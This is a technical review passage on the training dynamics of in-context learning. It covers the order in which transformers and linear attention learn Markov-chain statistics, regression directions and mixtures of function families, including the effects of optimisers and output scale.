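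Deora and colleagues found the same preference in linear regression. They mixed linear functions of 20 inputs with functions that used only the first 10. With 10 to 19 examples from the simpler family, a 10-input and a 20-input solution both fit perfectly, and the trained network's predictions matched the 10-input one. The main runs introduced low-dimensional functions first in training. Without this schedule, the network still reached the 10-input solution for such sequences, but took much longer.

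### Error curves for each family

Deora and colleagues plot the network's distance from each counting predictor over training, separately for first- and third-order test sequences. They use the plots to show that the network eventually distinguishes the two families, but they do not give step counts for each family or discuss which one the network learned first.

When first-order sequences made up between 10% and 90% of each batch, the network reliably learned pair counts for first-order chains, even when these were rare. As the share of first-order sequences rose, tetragram counts became harder to learn, and the network tended to make bigram-like predictions instead. It also needed more training steps to learn tetragram counts as the mixture became more unbalanced.

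Differences in reducible loss may contribute to this apparent simplicity bias, where simplicity means fewer counts. Averaged over all positions of a 300-token sequence, the bigram predictor improves on uniform guessing by roughly 0.23 nats per token for first-order chains. The tetragram predictor improves on it by only about 0.14 for third-order chains, because it has 27 rows to estimate instead of 3. At a 10% share of the data, the reducible loss is therefore 0.023 nats for the first-order family and only 0.014 for the third-order family. Pair counts also help slightly on third-order chains, so learning them reduces the loss somewhat at any mixture.

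The mixture with 10% first-order chains would be the most informative case. There the third-order family is nine times as frequent and has about five times as much reducible loss, so by both criteria the network should learn it first. If the error on first-order chains fell first instead, neither frequency nor the reducible loss of whole families could explain the order. The reported result, that the network learns pair counts in this mixture, doesn't show which family it learns first.

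Increasing the batch size from 32 to 64 sequences also let the network learn tetragram counts at higher shares of first-order chains. The larger batch makes each gradient less noisy. At a 90% share of first-order chains, a batch of 32 contains only about three third-order sequences. The network also trains on twice as many sequences in the same number of steps, while the families' frequencies and reducible loss stay the same.

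Network size has a similar effect. A six-layer network that represented each token with 30 numbers learned pair counts for first-order chains but failed to learn tetragram counts for third-order ones. All the wider networks learned both, and the widest took the fewest training steps. The simpler statistic therefore needs less capacity as well as fewer examples, but this again doesn't show when a sufficiently wide network learns each one.

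### Hidden product structure

In the chains discussed so far, the family with fewer free parameters also needs the simpler circuit. Feder and Urbanke constructed a case where this is doubtful. Each of 16 tokens stands for a pair of hidden values, one with 2 possibilities and the other with 8. The two values follow independent first-order chains, and a secret table, redrawn for every sequence, assigns the pairs to tokens. Someone who knew the table would have to estimate 58 free parameters (2 for the smaller chain and 56 for the larger), compared with 240 for an ordinary chain on 16 tokens that ignores the pairs.

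The optimal predictor isn't given the table, so it has to average over about 259 million distinct possibilities. Feder and Urbanke computed this average exactly and compared it with trained networks. They measured regret, the extra loss in bits relative to a predictor given the true transition probabilities. The results table gives the regret after 1,024 tokens.

| Predictor | Training sequences (millions) | Regret, run 1 | Regret, run 2 |
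| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers | 6.4 | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bayesian, ignores the pairs | – | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Bayesian, optimal | – | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks end near the predictor that ignores the pairs, and the eight-layer networks end near the optimal one. These are end points of different networks, so they do not show whether a single network learns the ordinary chain first and the hidden pairs later. The eight-layer networks are also wider than the first two-layer networks and were trained on four times as many sequences, with a different learning-rate schedule. The intermediate rows only partly separate these factors. Quadrupling the training data lowers the two-layer regret by about 0.014 bits, and moving from two to four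 layers at 6.4 million sequences, which also doubles the width, lowers it by 0.034 and 0.058 bits.

Predictors with similar regret can also make different predictions. After longer training, one two-layer network has slightly lower regret than the predictor that ignores the pairs. It might exploit part of the hidden structure or use ordinary pair counts with better smoothing. Measuring the distance between its outputs and those of both Bayesian predictors at successive checkpoints would show whether it passes through an unstructured stage.

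The comparison suggests that a family with fewer free parameters is not necessarily easier to learn. Feder and Urbanke propose that the network must first collect counts for each token, then compare them to find which tokens share a hidden value, and then predict. This would explain the need for more layers, but they present it as a hypothesis and haven't inspected the circuits. In a related experiment with 64 tokens and a fixed table, a two-layer network came close to optimal, which fits the idea that discovering the pairs is the hard part.

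They also trained networks on an equal mixture of three families of 64-token chains. One family had pairs with a fixed table, another had rows with no shared preference, and in the third, all rows shared an unknown preference for certain tokens. Over the first four predictions, the two-layer networks' loss was 0.105 and 0.131 bits higher than the optimal predictor's on the family with a shared preference, and at most 0.023 bits higher on either of the others. Since the families were equally frequent, frequency can't explain the difference. Again, this shows which family the finished networks handled worst, and four predictions cover only the beginning of a sequence.

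### Blends of context orders

Even with a full set of checkpoints, the stages may not be as discrete as names like "bigram" and "trigram" suggest. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show that a two-layer induction circuit can blend counts for contexts of different lengths. The second layer gives more attention to positions where more of the preceding tokens match the current context. If $m_s$ is the number of matches for position s, the probability of token j is

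$$p(j)=\frac{\sum_s e^{c\,m_s}\,\mathbf 1[x_s=j]}{\sum_s e^{c\,m_s}}$$

where c sets how strongly attention favours matches. At c = 0 all positions count equally, which gives a unigram predictor. As c grows, only exact matches count.

If the circuit matches only the current token in the context 1 2 1 2 1 2 1, the probability of 2 is $e^c/(e^c+1)$, because three earlier 1s are followed by a 2 and three 2s are followed by a 1. This probability is 0.5 at c = 0, 0.73 at c = 1 and 0.88 at c = 2, and approaches 1 as c grows. A single weight can therefore move the output continuously from single-token counts to pair counts. The change could still look abrupt in a loss curve if c rose quickly.

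When the circuit compares two tokens, partial matches include positions where only the older token agrees. D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks on second-order chains with five tokens, where exact matches are rare in short sequences. After training, the networks spread some attention over partial matches and came close to the optimal predictor. When every sequence began with a special start token, they instead attended to exact matches and the start token, which has the same effect as adding a constant to every count.

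In another version of the data, contexts that ended in the same token had similar transition probabilities. Networks trained on this version blended context orders even with a start token, and gave more weight to matching the most recent token than to matching the older one. The data explain that preference, since sharing only the older token did not make contexts' transition probabilities similar. In Varre and colleagues' chains, by contrast, the network learned to use the most recent token first even though that token had no special role in the data.

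These results come from fully trained networks, so they don't establish that c grows smoothly during training. They also make checkpoints harder to interpret, because an output halfway between the bigram and trigram predictors could come from a network in transition or from one that has already learned the best blend. To tell these apart, we need to compare the output with the optimal blended predictor as well as the pure counting predictors.

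## Linear regression: strong input directions before weak ones

Varre and colleagues' theory for Markov chains shows where training can stall, but not how long each stall lasts or which comes next. Researchers can calculate both for a simplified attention layer that learns linear regression in context. The task is Garg and colleagues', except that the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) find that the layer learns these directions one after another, starting with the one in which the inputs vary most.

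### The model and its loss

Each sequence contains N examples with $y_n=w\cdot x_n$ and a query input $x_q$, whose output the network must predict. Again, each sequence has a new w, whose components all have variance 1. The inputs come from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Λ. The eigenvectors of Λ are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its eigenvector.

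Ordinary attention passes its scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention uses the raw scores. Zhang and colleagues give each of H heads a key vector $k_i$, a query vector $q_i$ and a value weight $v_i$, and start the weights that the task doesn't need at zero. The prediction is then

$$\hat y_q=\sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)(q_i\cdot x_q),\qquad \beta=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n$$

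where β summarises the examples. Training lowers the squared error $L=\mathbb E(y_q-\hat y_q)^2$ by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Now take a head whose key and query both point along one eigenvector, and write k and q for their lengths. In a long context, the component of β along this eigenvector is close to λ times the component of w. The head therefore gets its part of the answer right if λvkq = 1, and otherwise contributes an error of $\lambda(1-\lambda vkq)^2$ to the loss. Differentiating with respect to v gives a growth rate of $\lambda^2kq(1-\lambda vkq)$. Training from small weights keeps v, k and q nearly equal, so a single equation describes the head:

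$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt}=\lambda^2v^2-\lambda^3v^5$$

where τ sets the unit of time. This is the long-context form of the equation that Zhang and colleagues derive. One factor of λ in the growth term comes from the loss, because a weak direction causes less error. The other comes from β, because the examples also carry a weaker signal about that direction.

While $v$ is small, only the growth term matters. A head that starts at $v_0$ takes about $\tau/(\lambda^2v_0)$ to grow to full size. Growth is slow for most of this time and very fast at the end, so the loss stays flat and then drops.

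### An example with two eigenvalues

Suppose the inputs have two dimensions, with variance 0.8 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. Under the published scaling, learning time is proportional to $\lambda^{-2}$, so the weak direction takes $(0.8/0.2)^2=16$ times as long to learn as the strong one. If both heads start at 0.05, the strong direction takes about 31 units of time and the weak one about 500.

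In a long context, the loss starts at 1, falls to 0.2 when the network learns the strong direction, and reaches zero when it learns the weak one. With only 31 examples, β is noisy, and Zhang and colleagues' formula for finite contexts gives losses of 1, 0.25 and 0.09 at these three stages.

Between the two drops, the network predicts $w_1x_1$ instead of the correct $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. This is principal component regression, which fits the output using only the directions in which the inputs vary most. The network again matches a reference predictor for a simpler world, where the weak direction has no effect on the output.

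Zhang and colleagues simulated inputs with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In six runs, the loss fell in four steps whose levels matched the formula, and the later plateaus lasted longer. At each drop, the key vector of one more head lined up with a new eigenvector.

Frequency can't explain this order because every direction occurs in every sequence, and the number of heads can't explain it because each direction on its own needs one head. The reducible loss ranks the directions correctly, since learning a direction lowers the loss by about λ, but it doesn't determine the speed by itself. If the component of w along a direction has variance s instead of 1, the same calculation gives a reducible loss of sλ and a growth rate proportional to $s\lambda^2$. A direction with λ = 2 and s = 0.5 then has the same reducible loss as one with λ = 0.5 and s = 2, but its growth rate is four times as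 high.

### From saddle to saddle

A saddle is a stationary point of the loss from which the loss decreases along some paths. With two eigenvectors, the layer has four stationary predictors: it may have learned neither direction, only the strong one, only the weak one, or both. Training from small weights goes from neither to only the strong one to both, which is another example of saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In D dimensions, there are $2^D$ stationary predictors, and training visits D + 1 of them. Training also skips some of the near-stationary predictors for Markov chains, but here it is clearly because stronger directions grow faster.

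*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains why these stages match smaller networks. As with the spare head in Varre and colleagues' construction, a head whose weights are all zero has zero gradient, so it stays at zero. A two-head network with one such head therefore trains exactly like a one-head network and is stationary wherever the one-head network would settle. With small random initial weights, the heads start close to zero but not exactly at it, so the network eventually escapes this stationary point and a second head grows.

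Zhang, Saxe and Latham use the equation dv/dt = v², in which large weights grow disproportionately fast, to explain why the heads don't all grow at once. If two heads start at 0.02 and 0.01, the smaller one has only reached 0.0196 by the time the larger one reaches 1. Under exponential growth, dv/dt = v, it would have reached 0.5. Small differences in the starting weights are therefore enough to make the heads grow at different times, even if nothing in the data distinguishes them.

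This was tested by making three directions equally strong. In an ordinary two-layer linear network, where growth near zero is exponential, the later plateaus disappeared and the network learned all three directions at once. In linear attention, the plateaus became shorter but remained. Adding heads also shortened them, because with more random starting values the largest ones lie closer together.

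In linear attention, competition between heads therefore makes the network learn in stages, while the eigenvalues determine which direction it learns next. Zhang, Saxe and Latham call the result a simplicity bias, with simplicity measured by the number of heads (or hidden neurons, in other networks). That measure predicts that the network will use one head before two, but not that the first head will learn the strong direction.

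### When the stages merge

Many theoretical papers multiply each head's key and query matrices together and train the product as a single matrix. Zhang and colleagues show that this version has only two stationary predictors, zero and the same final solution as with separate matrices, and that its loss drops once. Near zero, the gradient is still larger along the strong directions, but the loss has no plateau between learning them and learning the weak ones. A single head can represent the complete solution, so the network doesn't need to add heads one at a time.

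Merging the key and query matrices also shortens the initial plateau. For a starting size $v_0$, the plateau's length grows as $1/v_0$ with separate matrices but only as $\log(1/v_0)$ with a merged one. At $v_0 = 0.01$, that is 100 against 4.6, up to constants. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses an attention model in which some weights condense onto a single direction within a similarly logarithmic time, while the query and key weights remain near their small starting values. The parts of an attention layer can therefore grow at different times, unlike in the one-equation description above.

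Real attention heads have several key-query pairs each. In the linear model, all the pairs in a head share one value weight, and once that weight has grown, the remaining pairs learn faster. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on eight directions with different numbers of pairs per head. They saw eight plateaus with one pair per head but only two conspicuous ones with four, at the start and after four directions had been learned. A loss curve can therefore have far fewer plateaus than the number of directions the network learned in sequence.

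The starting weights also have to be small. Larger ones shorten every plateau, and at the largest scale Zhang and colleagues tried, the loss fell smoothly from the start. At intermediate scales, according to Zhang, Saxe and Latham, the network still learns roughly from simple to complex, but with less pronounced plateaus.

### Directions that two task groups share

In the calculation so far, every direction is equally frequent. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, instead draw w from two groups with equal probability. Each group uses only some of the directions, and some directions belong to both. The inputs now have the same variance in every direction, so any difference in learning speed must come from the tasks.

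A shared direction affects the output in every sequence, while an unshared one does so in only half. If each group uses r directions and has total variance 1, the variance of w averaged over all sequences is 1/r along a shared direction and 1/(2r) along an unshared one. These averages appear in the equations in the same place as s above, so the weights for shared directions have twice the growth rate.

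The same equations would apply to a direction that had half the variance but occurred in every sequence. In this model, frequency matters only because it multiplies the variance, as in the product that Huang and colleagues call utility. If one group made up 90% of the data, its directions would have nine times the growth rate of the other group's. The network would learn the shared directions first, then the larger group's, then the smaller group's.

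A factor of two in growth rate is enough for a nearly complete separation. Kwon and colleagues use one head whose key and query matrices cover all directions. For key weights that start at α, they derive

$$\lambda_{\text{ind}}\approx\sqrt{\alpha\,\lambda_{\text{over}}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{ind}}$ are now the key weights for shared and unshared directions, not eigenvalues of the inputs. In their simulation, α is 0.005, with six shared and four unshared directions. When the network has learned the shared directions, the formula puts the unshared ones at less than 1% of their final strength. They catch up quickly afterwards, because the value weight is already large. The shared stage takes a time proportional to 1/α, the unshared one only log(1/α).

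The derivation assumes that this relation holds until the shared directions stop growing, but simulations of the equations agree with it. The derivation also covers parts of tasks, not whole task families. The network learns what the two groups have in common and then the rest, so it doesn't learn either group before the other.

Kwon and colleagues also conclude that mixing the groups shortens the initial plateau relative to a single group covering all the directions. The largest reduction is about 17%, when roughly 17% of the directions are shared. (The printed definition of the shared fraction divides by r, but the formulas for the growth times require dividing by the total number of directions.) The shorter plateau depends on giving w the same total variance in both settings, which makes the shared directions stronger than any direction in the single group. If each active direction had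 the same variance in both settings instead, the mixture would be slower under the same equations. In either case, the shared directions are learned before the unshared ones.

### The optimiser's part in the order

All these results assume gradient descent, which takes larger steps where the gradient is larger. Muon, an optimiser that some developers now use for language models, takes steps of roughly equal size in all the separate directions that make up a weight matrix's gradient. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses Spectral GD, a simplified form of Muon that has no momentum and makes the step sizes exactly equal.

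On linear attention, Spectral GD trains all heads simultaneously and at the same rate, without passing through saddles. Each of v, k and q grows in proportion to time, so their product grows as t³. For long contexts, this product has to reach 1/λ, so the learning time is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. Dragutinović and colleagues compare this with a two-layer linear network, where the product of two weights has to reach the singular value s, the strength of a direction in the relation between inputs and outputs. The table gives the time for the weak direction divided by the time for the strong one.

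| Model and strengths | Gradient descent | Spectral GD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear attention, λ = 0.8 and 0.2 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Two-layer linear network, s = 0.8 and 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 |

In linear attention, the strong direction still finishes first under Spectral GD, but both directions grow from the start. In the two-layer network, the weak direction finishes first, even though it accounts for less of the loss. Under Spectral GD, the order depends on how far the weights have to move. Reducible loss therefore predicts the order for gradient descent in these models, but not for every optimiser. Frequency should also matter much less under Spectral GD, because making a direction rarer shrinks its gradient without changing the weights required to fit it.

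The theorem for linear attention assumes that there are as many heads as directions and that the starting weights are already aligned with the eigenvectors. The second assumption removes much of the competition between heads. But Dragutinović and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns the directions one at a time under the same assumptions, so the assumptions alone don't explain the difference.

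They also tested the full Muon on a convolutional network for images. Each image contained a handwritten digit and a bright pixel whose position revealed the label. The network relied on the digit alone for much longer when trained with ordinary gradient descent than when trained with Muon.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a less clear case. It computes the gradient at weights that it has first shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, report that SAM learns the directions in linear attention at more even intervals than gradient descent does. For a shift of size ρ, they approximate early training by

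$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt}=\lambda^2v^2-\frac{2\rho}{\sqrt3}\lambda^2v$$

Both terms contain λ², so for equal small starting weights this equation leaves the ratio of 16 almost unchanged. If v is below $2\rho/\sqrt3$, the weight shrinks. Their simulations, which are better evidence, show more evenly spaced drops in the loss. Gangavarapu and colleagues found a similar pattern with plain gradient descent when they repeated the examples that the network otherwise learned late. This fits the calculation for shared directions, where higher frequency also means faster growth.

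### What carries over to softmax attention

Zhang and colleagues repeated their four-direction experiment with softmax attention. As with linear attention, the loss dropped once with a merged key-query matrix and several times, with slow phases in between, with separate keys and queries. But the loss curves don't show which direction the network learned at each drop, and the $\lambda^{-2}$ law and the count of $2^D$ stationary predictors were derived for the linear model.

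Part of the general theory covers softmax. Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove that copying a trained head and splitting its value weights between the two copies preserves a stationary point in any softmax attention layer. But the saddles that linear attention passes through in training are of another kind, with unused heads at zero. These saddles require a head with zero key and query weights to compute nothing. A softmax head with those weights computes a uniform average of the context, so its value weights can receive a gradient immediately. The explanation of one-head-at-a-time learning therefore doesn't automatically extend to softmax.

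*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) analyzes softmax attention directly, tracking the attention and output weights of a one-layer model as it trains on linear regression. It drops higher-order terms to keep the analysis manageable.

The evidence on shared directions and on Muon is also less direct for softmax transformers. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a standard softmax transformer, on task groups with shared directions. Its loss fell sooner than with a single group, but the total loss can't show whether the model learned the shared directions first.

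Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After ordinary gradient descent, it could also count in steps of −2, nearly as well as in steps of 2, and it relied mostly on one head. After training with Muon, it counted poorly in steps of −2 and used its heads more equally. The finished networks differ as one would expect if Muon trains the heads together, but the researchers didn't measure when each head learned.

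## Mixtures of linear and nonlinear functions

Zhang and colleagues' calculation covers data in which every function is linear. There is little evidence that transformers learn linear function families before nonlinear ones, and few papers report a separate learning curve for each family. In one large set of learning times, a network trained on six families together learned linear functions before quadratic ones, but among networks trained on a single family, those given quadratic functions learned sooner than those given linear functions.

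The experiments extend Garg and colleagues' setup to several families of functions. The usual ones are:

- Linear functions, w·x with random weights w. In the sparse version, all but three weights are zero.
- Quadratic functions, usually a random weighted sum of all squares and pairwise products of the inputs.
- LeakyReLU functions, which equal w·x where that is positive and half of it where it is negative.
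- Decision trees, which make a few splits on the inputs and output the number stored at the end of the branch.
- Small neural networks with one hidden layer.

Panwar and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer for 500,000 steps on linear functions mixed with decision trees, and another on decision trees mixed with small neural networks. After training, each transformer did about as well on each family in its mixture as a transformer trained on that family alone. They report only final errors for these mixtures, which don't show which family the transformers learned first.

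### Learning times for each family

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) report times for each family in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*. They trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless functions of ten inputs, with 120 pairs per sequence. They divided each family's loss by the loss of the best predictor that uses only the input and ignores the examples, so every family plateaus at a loss of about 1. A family leaves the plateau when its training loss, averaged over 100 steps, falls below 0.8. Its learning is complete when the squared error on the last output falls below 0.2. The table gives both times in thousands of steps, averaged over three seeds, with completion in brackets.

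| Families in training | Linear | Sparse linear | LeakyReLU | Quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 35.6 (41.1) | 33.8 (39.6) | 9.7 (10.7) | 17.1 (19.2) |
| Four | 3.5 (4.5) | 4.0 (5.0) | 2.6 (3.4) | 3.2 (5.8) |
| Six | 1.9 (2.4) | 1.9 (2.4) | 1.9 (2.4) | 2.4 (4.8) |

When trained alone, quadratic functions take about half as many steps to learn as linear ones. In the six-family mixture (the other two families are parity tasks), linear functions leave the plateau 500 steps earlier than quadratic ones and finish in half the time. With four families, quadratic functions leave the plateau before linear ones but finish after them. The four-family row averages each family's results over all the four-family mixtures that contain it, so its columns come from partly different networks. Only the six-family row compares the families within the same networks.

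The single-family times are also less certain than they look in the table. Another table in the same paper lists what appear to be single-family times of 2,800 steps for linear functions and 10,200 for quadratic ones, which reverses the order. For a third experiment, Kim and colleagues saved a network as it left the linear plateau, at 19,000 steps. They don't explain why the linear figure varies. The times for mixtures agree better. When one of five families made up half the data and the others an eighth each, the network left the linear plateau at 2,000 steps and the quadratic one at 2,400.

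Neither cutoff requires the same amount of learning for every family. Ten examples determine a linear function of ten inputs, so the lowest possible loss averaged over 120 positions is about 0.05. A quadratic function has 55 coefficients, so its lowest possible loss is about 0.2. To reduce the loss from 1 to 0.8, the network has to remove about 21% of the reducible loss on linear functions but 26% on quadratic ones. For LeakyReLU functions, the best linear function already accounts for 90% of the mean squared output, so a network can leave that plateau without having learned the nonlinearity.

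The completion cutoff favours linear functions more strongly. Suppose a network used only the average of output times input, which is β in the linear attention model. After 119 examples and with the best scaling, its error on linear functions would be about 8% of the variance. With 55 features instead of ten, the error would be about 32%, if we treat the features as independent normal inputs. A network could therefore use equally crude methods on both families and appear to have mastered only the linear one.

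Kim and colleagues also compared the network with a reference predictor during the plateau. To make the comparison informative, they gave the linear weights an average of −0.5 and the quadratic weights an average of 0.5. The network's output closely matched the average linear function on linear sequences and the average quadratic function on quadratic ones, so it had learned to tell the two families apart before it could fit individual functions from either. It predicted as if in a simpler world where each family contains a single function.

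### Why joint training shortens the plateau

In the six-family mixture, each family gets only a sixth of every batch of 64 sequences, so the network leaves the linear plateau after about 20,000 linear sequences, compared with 2.3 million when it trains on linear functions alone. If families only competed for the network's weights, a smaller share of the data should have delayed each of them. Kim and colleagues also saw the speed-up in Mamba and Hyena, two architectures that process sequences without standard attention, so it isn't specific to transformers. It also appeared in a task where the network learns from examples which of four words to select. This took over 180,000 steps alone, but the plateau shrank to 3,200 steps when a two-word version was added to the training data.

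Their explanation is that the families share some structure, that learning this structure takes up most of the plateau, and that seeing it in several forms makes it easier to learn. To test this, they saved networks that were just leaving the plateau on one family and trained them on another. The new plateaus were shorter, as expected if the networks had already learned some of the shared structure. As an analogy without in-context learning, they also trained a two-layer network with 15 outputs that all depend on the same hidden features. The plateau was much shorter when the outputs combined those features in systematically different ways than when the combinations all came from one distribution.

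The shared structure is still unknown. Kim and colleagues tested one candidate, the induction head, by first training networks on a retrieval task that an induction head solves, but this did not significantly shorten the later plateaus. Shared input directions are also unlikely to explain the speed-up. Kwon and colleagues calculated that in linear attention, shared directions shorten the plateau by at most about 17%, whereas the linear plateau in the table shrinks by 95%.

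Some mixtures help a model learn only one of their task families. Kim and colleagues mixed quadratic functions with sequences from random automata (machines that move between states according to fixed rules), which shortened the plateau for the quadratic functions but not for the automata.

These results complicate any ranking of families by their own frequency or reducible loss, because several families share the same weights. If linear and quadratic functions both need some component, both contribute to its gradient and its reducible loss. The network can then do better on a rare family by using components it learned mostly from the others.

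Families may still compete after the model has learned what they share. In the six-family mixture, quadratic functions take 2,400 steps to finish being learned after leaving the plateau, while linear functions take only 500. Limited capacity can also cause competition, as in Deora and colleagues' narrow network, which learned pair counts but not tetragram counts.

### Unequal output scales

Nonlinear families often have larger or smaller outputs than linear ones, which directly affects the training loss. Panwar and colleagues encountered this problem with two linear families. Functions of 20 inputs with random weights have outputs of variance 20, and sparse ones with three non-zero weights have variance 3. A transformer trained on equal shares of the two learned ordinary least squares and used it for both. Least squares needs 20 examples to solve a sparse function, while a method that exploits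 the zeros can solve it with fewer.

The network stopped at the least-squares solution because exploiting sparsity would have reduced the loss only slightly more. Averaged over contexts of 0 to 40 examples, least squares leaves about a quarter of the variance as error. In the equal mixture, learning least squares lowers the loss by about 8.6, and exploiting sparsity can lower it by at most another 0.4.

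Raising the sparse share to 87% led the network to learn both methods, as did rescaling the outputs so that both families had variance 1. Each change makes frequency times variance about equal for the two families. With the 87% share, for example, 0.87 × 3 and 0.13 × 20 are both about 2.6. The changes raise the extra gain from at most 5% of the first gain to at most 17%. A mixture of ordinary linear functions with functions whose weights are all 1 or −1 needed no such change, because both families have variance 20.

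In a run on the 87% mixture without a schedule of increasing difficulty, the network still used least squares for both families at step 500,000. By step 800,000, after a sharp drop in the error on sparse functions, it had also learned the sparse method. It learned this method second even though sparse functions were almost seven times as frequent and need fewer examples. A bias toward more frequent families would produce the opposite order, and so would a simplicity bias based on the number of examples needed. The order is easier to explain in terms of predictors than families, because least squares lowers the loss on every sequence, while the sparse method improves on least squares only in some.

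Scale differences were much larger in Bhasin, Ossowski and colleagues (2024), *How does Multi-Task Training Affect Transformer In-Context Capabilities?* They used three families that depend on the inputs only through t = w·x:

$$\varphi_1=t,\qquad \varphi_2=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big(t+\frac{t^2-1}{\sqrt2}\Big),\qquad \varphi_3=\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big(t+\frac{t^2-1}{\sqrt2}+\frac{t^3-3t}{\sqrt6}\Big)$$

They trained a model with 22.4 million parameters for 500,000 steps, with 100 pairs per sequence, under three schedules. The sequential schedule spent a third of training on each family, in order of degree. The mixed schedule also introduced a new family at the start of each third, but kept sampling the earlier ones. The random schedule sampled all three families throughout, so it was the only one that didn't impose an order.

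By the end of training, the network trained on the random schedule could handle linear and cubic functions but not quadratic ones. The network trained on the mixed schedule could handle all three families. The one trained on the sequential schedule could handle none, which Bhasin and colleagues attribute to the network forgetting earlier families. They give no curves showing when the randomly trained network learned each family.

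The three formulas would give equal variance if t had variance 1, but the weights in w are standard normal, so with 20 inputs t has a variance of about 20. The mean squared outputs are therefore about 20 for linear functions, 330 for quadratic and 8,900 for cubic. The cubic figure, divided by the number of inputs, matches the starting error of about 450 that Bhasin and colleagues report. In an equal mixture, cubic functions account for 96% of the initial loss, quadratic functions for less than 4% and linear ones for 0.2%. Quadratic functions rank in the middle by both degree and reducible loss, so neither ranking predicts that they alone would fail.

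One possible reason is that a network that can already estimate w from linear correlations has a head start on cubic functions but almost none on quadratic ones. For weights of typical length, the best linear function of the inputs accounts for 58% of the mean squared output of φ₃, but only 3% for φ₂. None of the five networks trained only on quadratic functions converged, compared with 60% of the networks trained on the mixed schedule.

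Kim and colleagues' networks learned quadratic functions in under 20,000 steps when trained on them alone, but those functions belong to a different family from φ₂. Each is a weighted sum of squares and products of the inputs, so a network can compute those 55 terms and then do linear regression. In φ₂, the unknown weights are also squared. The claim that transformers learn linear functions before quadratic ones is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which quadratic functions it covers.

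The mixed schedule also needed less data. Its network saw a ninth as many cubic examples as a network trained only on cubic functions, and did about as well on them. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that learning one family helps with learning another, although here the schedule imposed the order of the families.

### Preference along the context and order during training

A trained network's preference for simple functions when it has few examples doesn't show what it learned first. In Panwar and colleagues' mixtures of sine and cosine waves, that preference followed the training data. The network's predictions also improved with more examples in the context, roughly as the mixture formula implies. With fewer than 20 examples, it did much better than regression on all ten frequencies but worse than regression restricted to the frequencies the function could contain.

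Training speed did depend on the frequencies themselves. The mixture that favours high frequencies nearly mirrors the one that favours low frequencies, with families that contain only the highest frequency, the highest two, and so on. Training converged much more slowly on the high-frequency mixture than on the low-frequency one when the maximum frequency was 5, and the network failed to learn the high-frequency mixture when the maximum was 10.

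Both mixtures have the same number of families and the same concentration of data on certain frequencies, so these factors can't explain the difference. High frequencies themselves seem to be harder to learn, perhaps because the network must represent each input more precisely to follow a fast wave. This supports a simplicity bias in training, if lower-frequency waves count as simpler. But Panwar and colleagues report only that the whole mixture converged more slowly, not the order in which a network learned the waves.

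In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained networks on linear and quadratic functions, then tested them on contexts that switched from one family to the other partway through, which never happened in training. The error on the second family rose with more examples from the first and fell with more examples after the switch. Networks trained on the random or mixed schedule had only slightly lower errors when the linear family came second than when the quadratic family did, so they showed little sign of a general preference for linear functions.

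By contrast, a network trained first on linear and then only on quadratic functions recovered well after a switch to quadratic functions and much worse after a switch to linear ones. It did better on quadratic functions because it trained on them last, even though it had learned linear functions first.

### Steepness of the function class

One theory relates training speed to how steep functions are, instead of how nonlinear. The steepness measure is the Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how much the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, analyse a one-layer softmax attention model whose inputs come from a finite list of feature vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$. The prediction is an average of the outputs in the context,

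$$\hat y=\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k\,f(v_k)$$

where $A_k$ is the total attention on examples whose input is $v_k$. The model gets the answer right if it puts all its attention on examples with the same input as the query. It then copies their output and never has to fit a function, which is why the theory can cover such a broad class.

Li and colleagues require every feature to have at least one other feature at which the function differs by an amount of order L times the distance. Up to constant factors, the loss is then

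$$L^2\Delta^2\sum_{k}P(x_q=v_k)\,\mathbb E\big[(1-A_k)^2\big]$$

where $x_q$ is the query and Δ is the typical distance between features. Training starts with equal attention on all examples. The threshold between the two regimes is of order 1/(Δδ), where δ is the deviation that the proof allows in how often each feature appears in a context.

If L is below the threshold, the gradients are small, attention concentrates slowly but steadily, and training can use larger steps. If L is above it, attention to the right examples rises rapidly at first, then slowly approaches its final value, and training needs smaller steps. Neither regime is always faster. Flat functions may converge sooner when the target accuracy is high, but a sufficiently large L speeds up training by making the features easier to separate. Li and colleagues prove that the error gets close to zero in polynomial time in both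 regimes.

This doesn't imply that linear functions are learned first, since 10x, for example, is steeper than sin x. In this model, steepness is also hard to separate from output scale. Multiplying all outputs by c multiplies L by c and both the loss and the gradient by c², which has the same effect on gradient descent as keeping the original functions and multiplying the learning rate by c². Rescaling a function class can therefore move it across the threshold without changing the shape of its functions.

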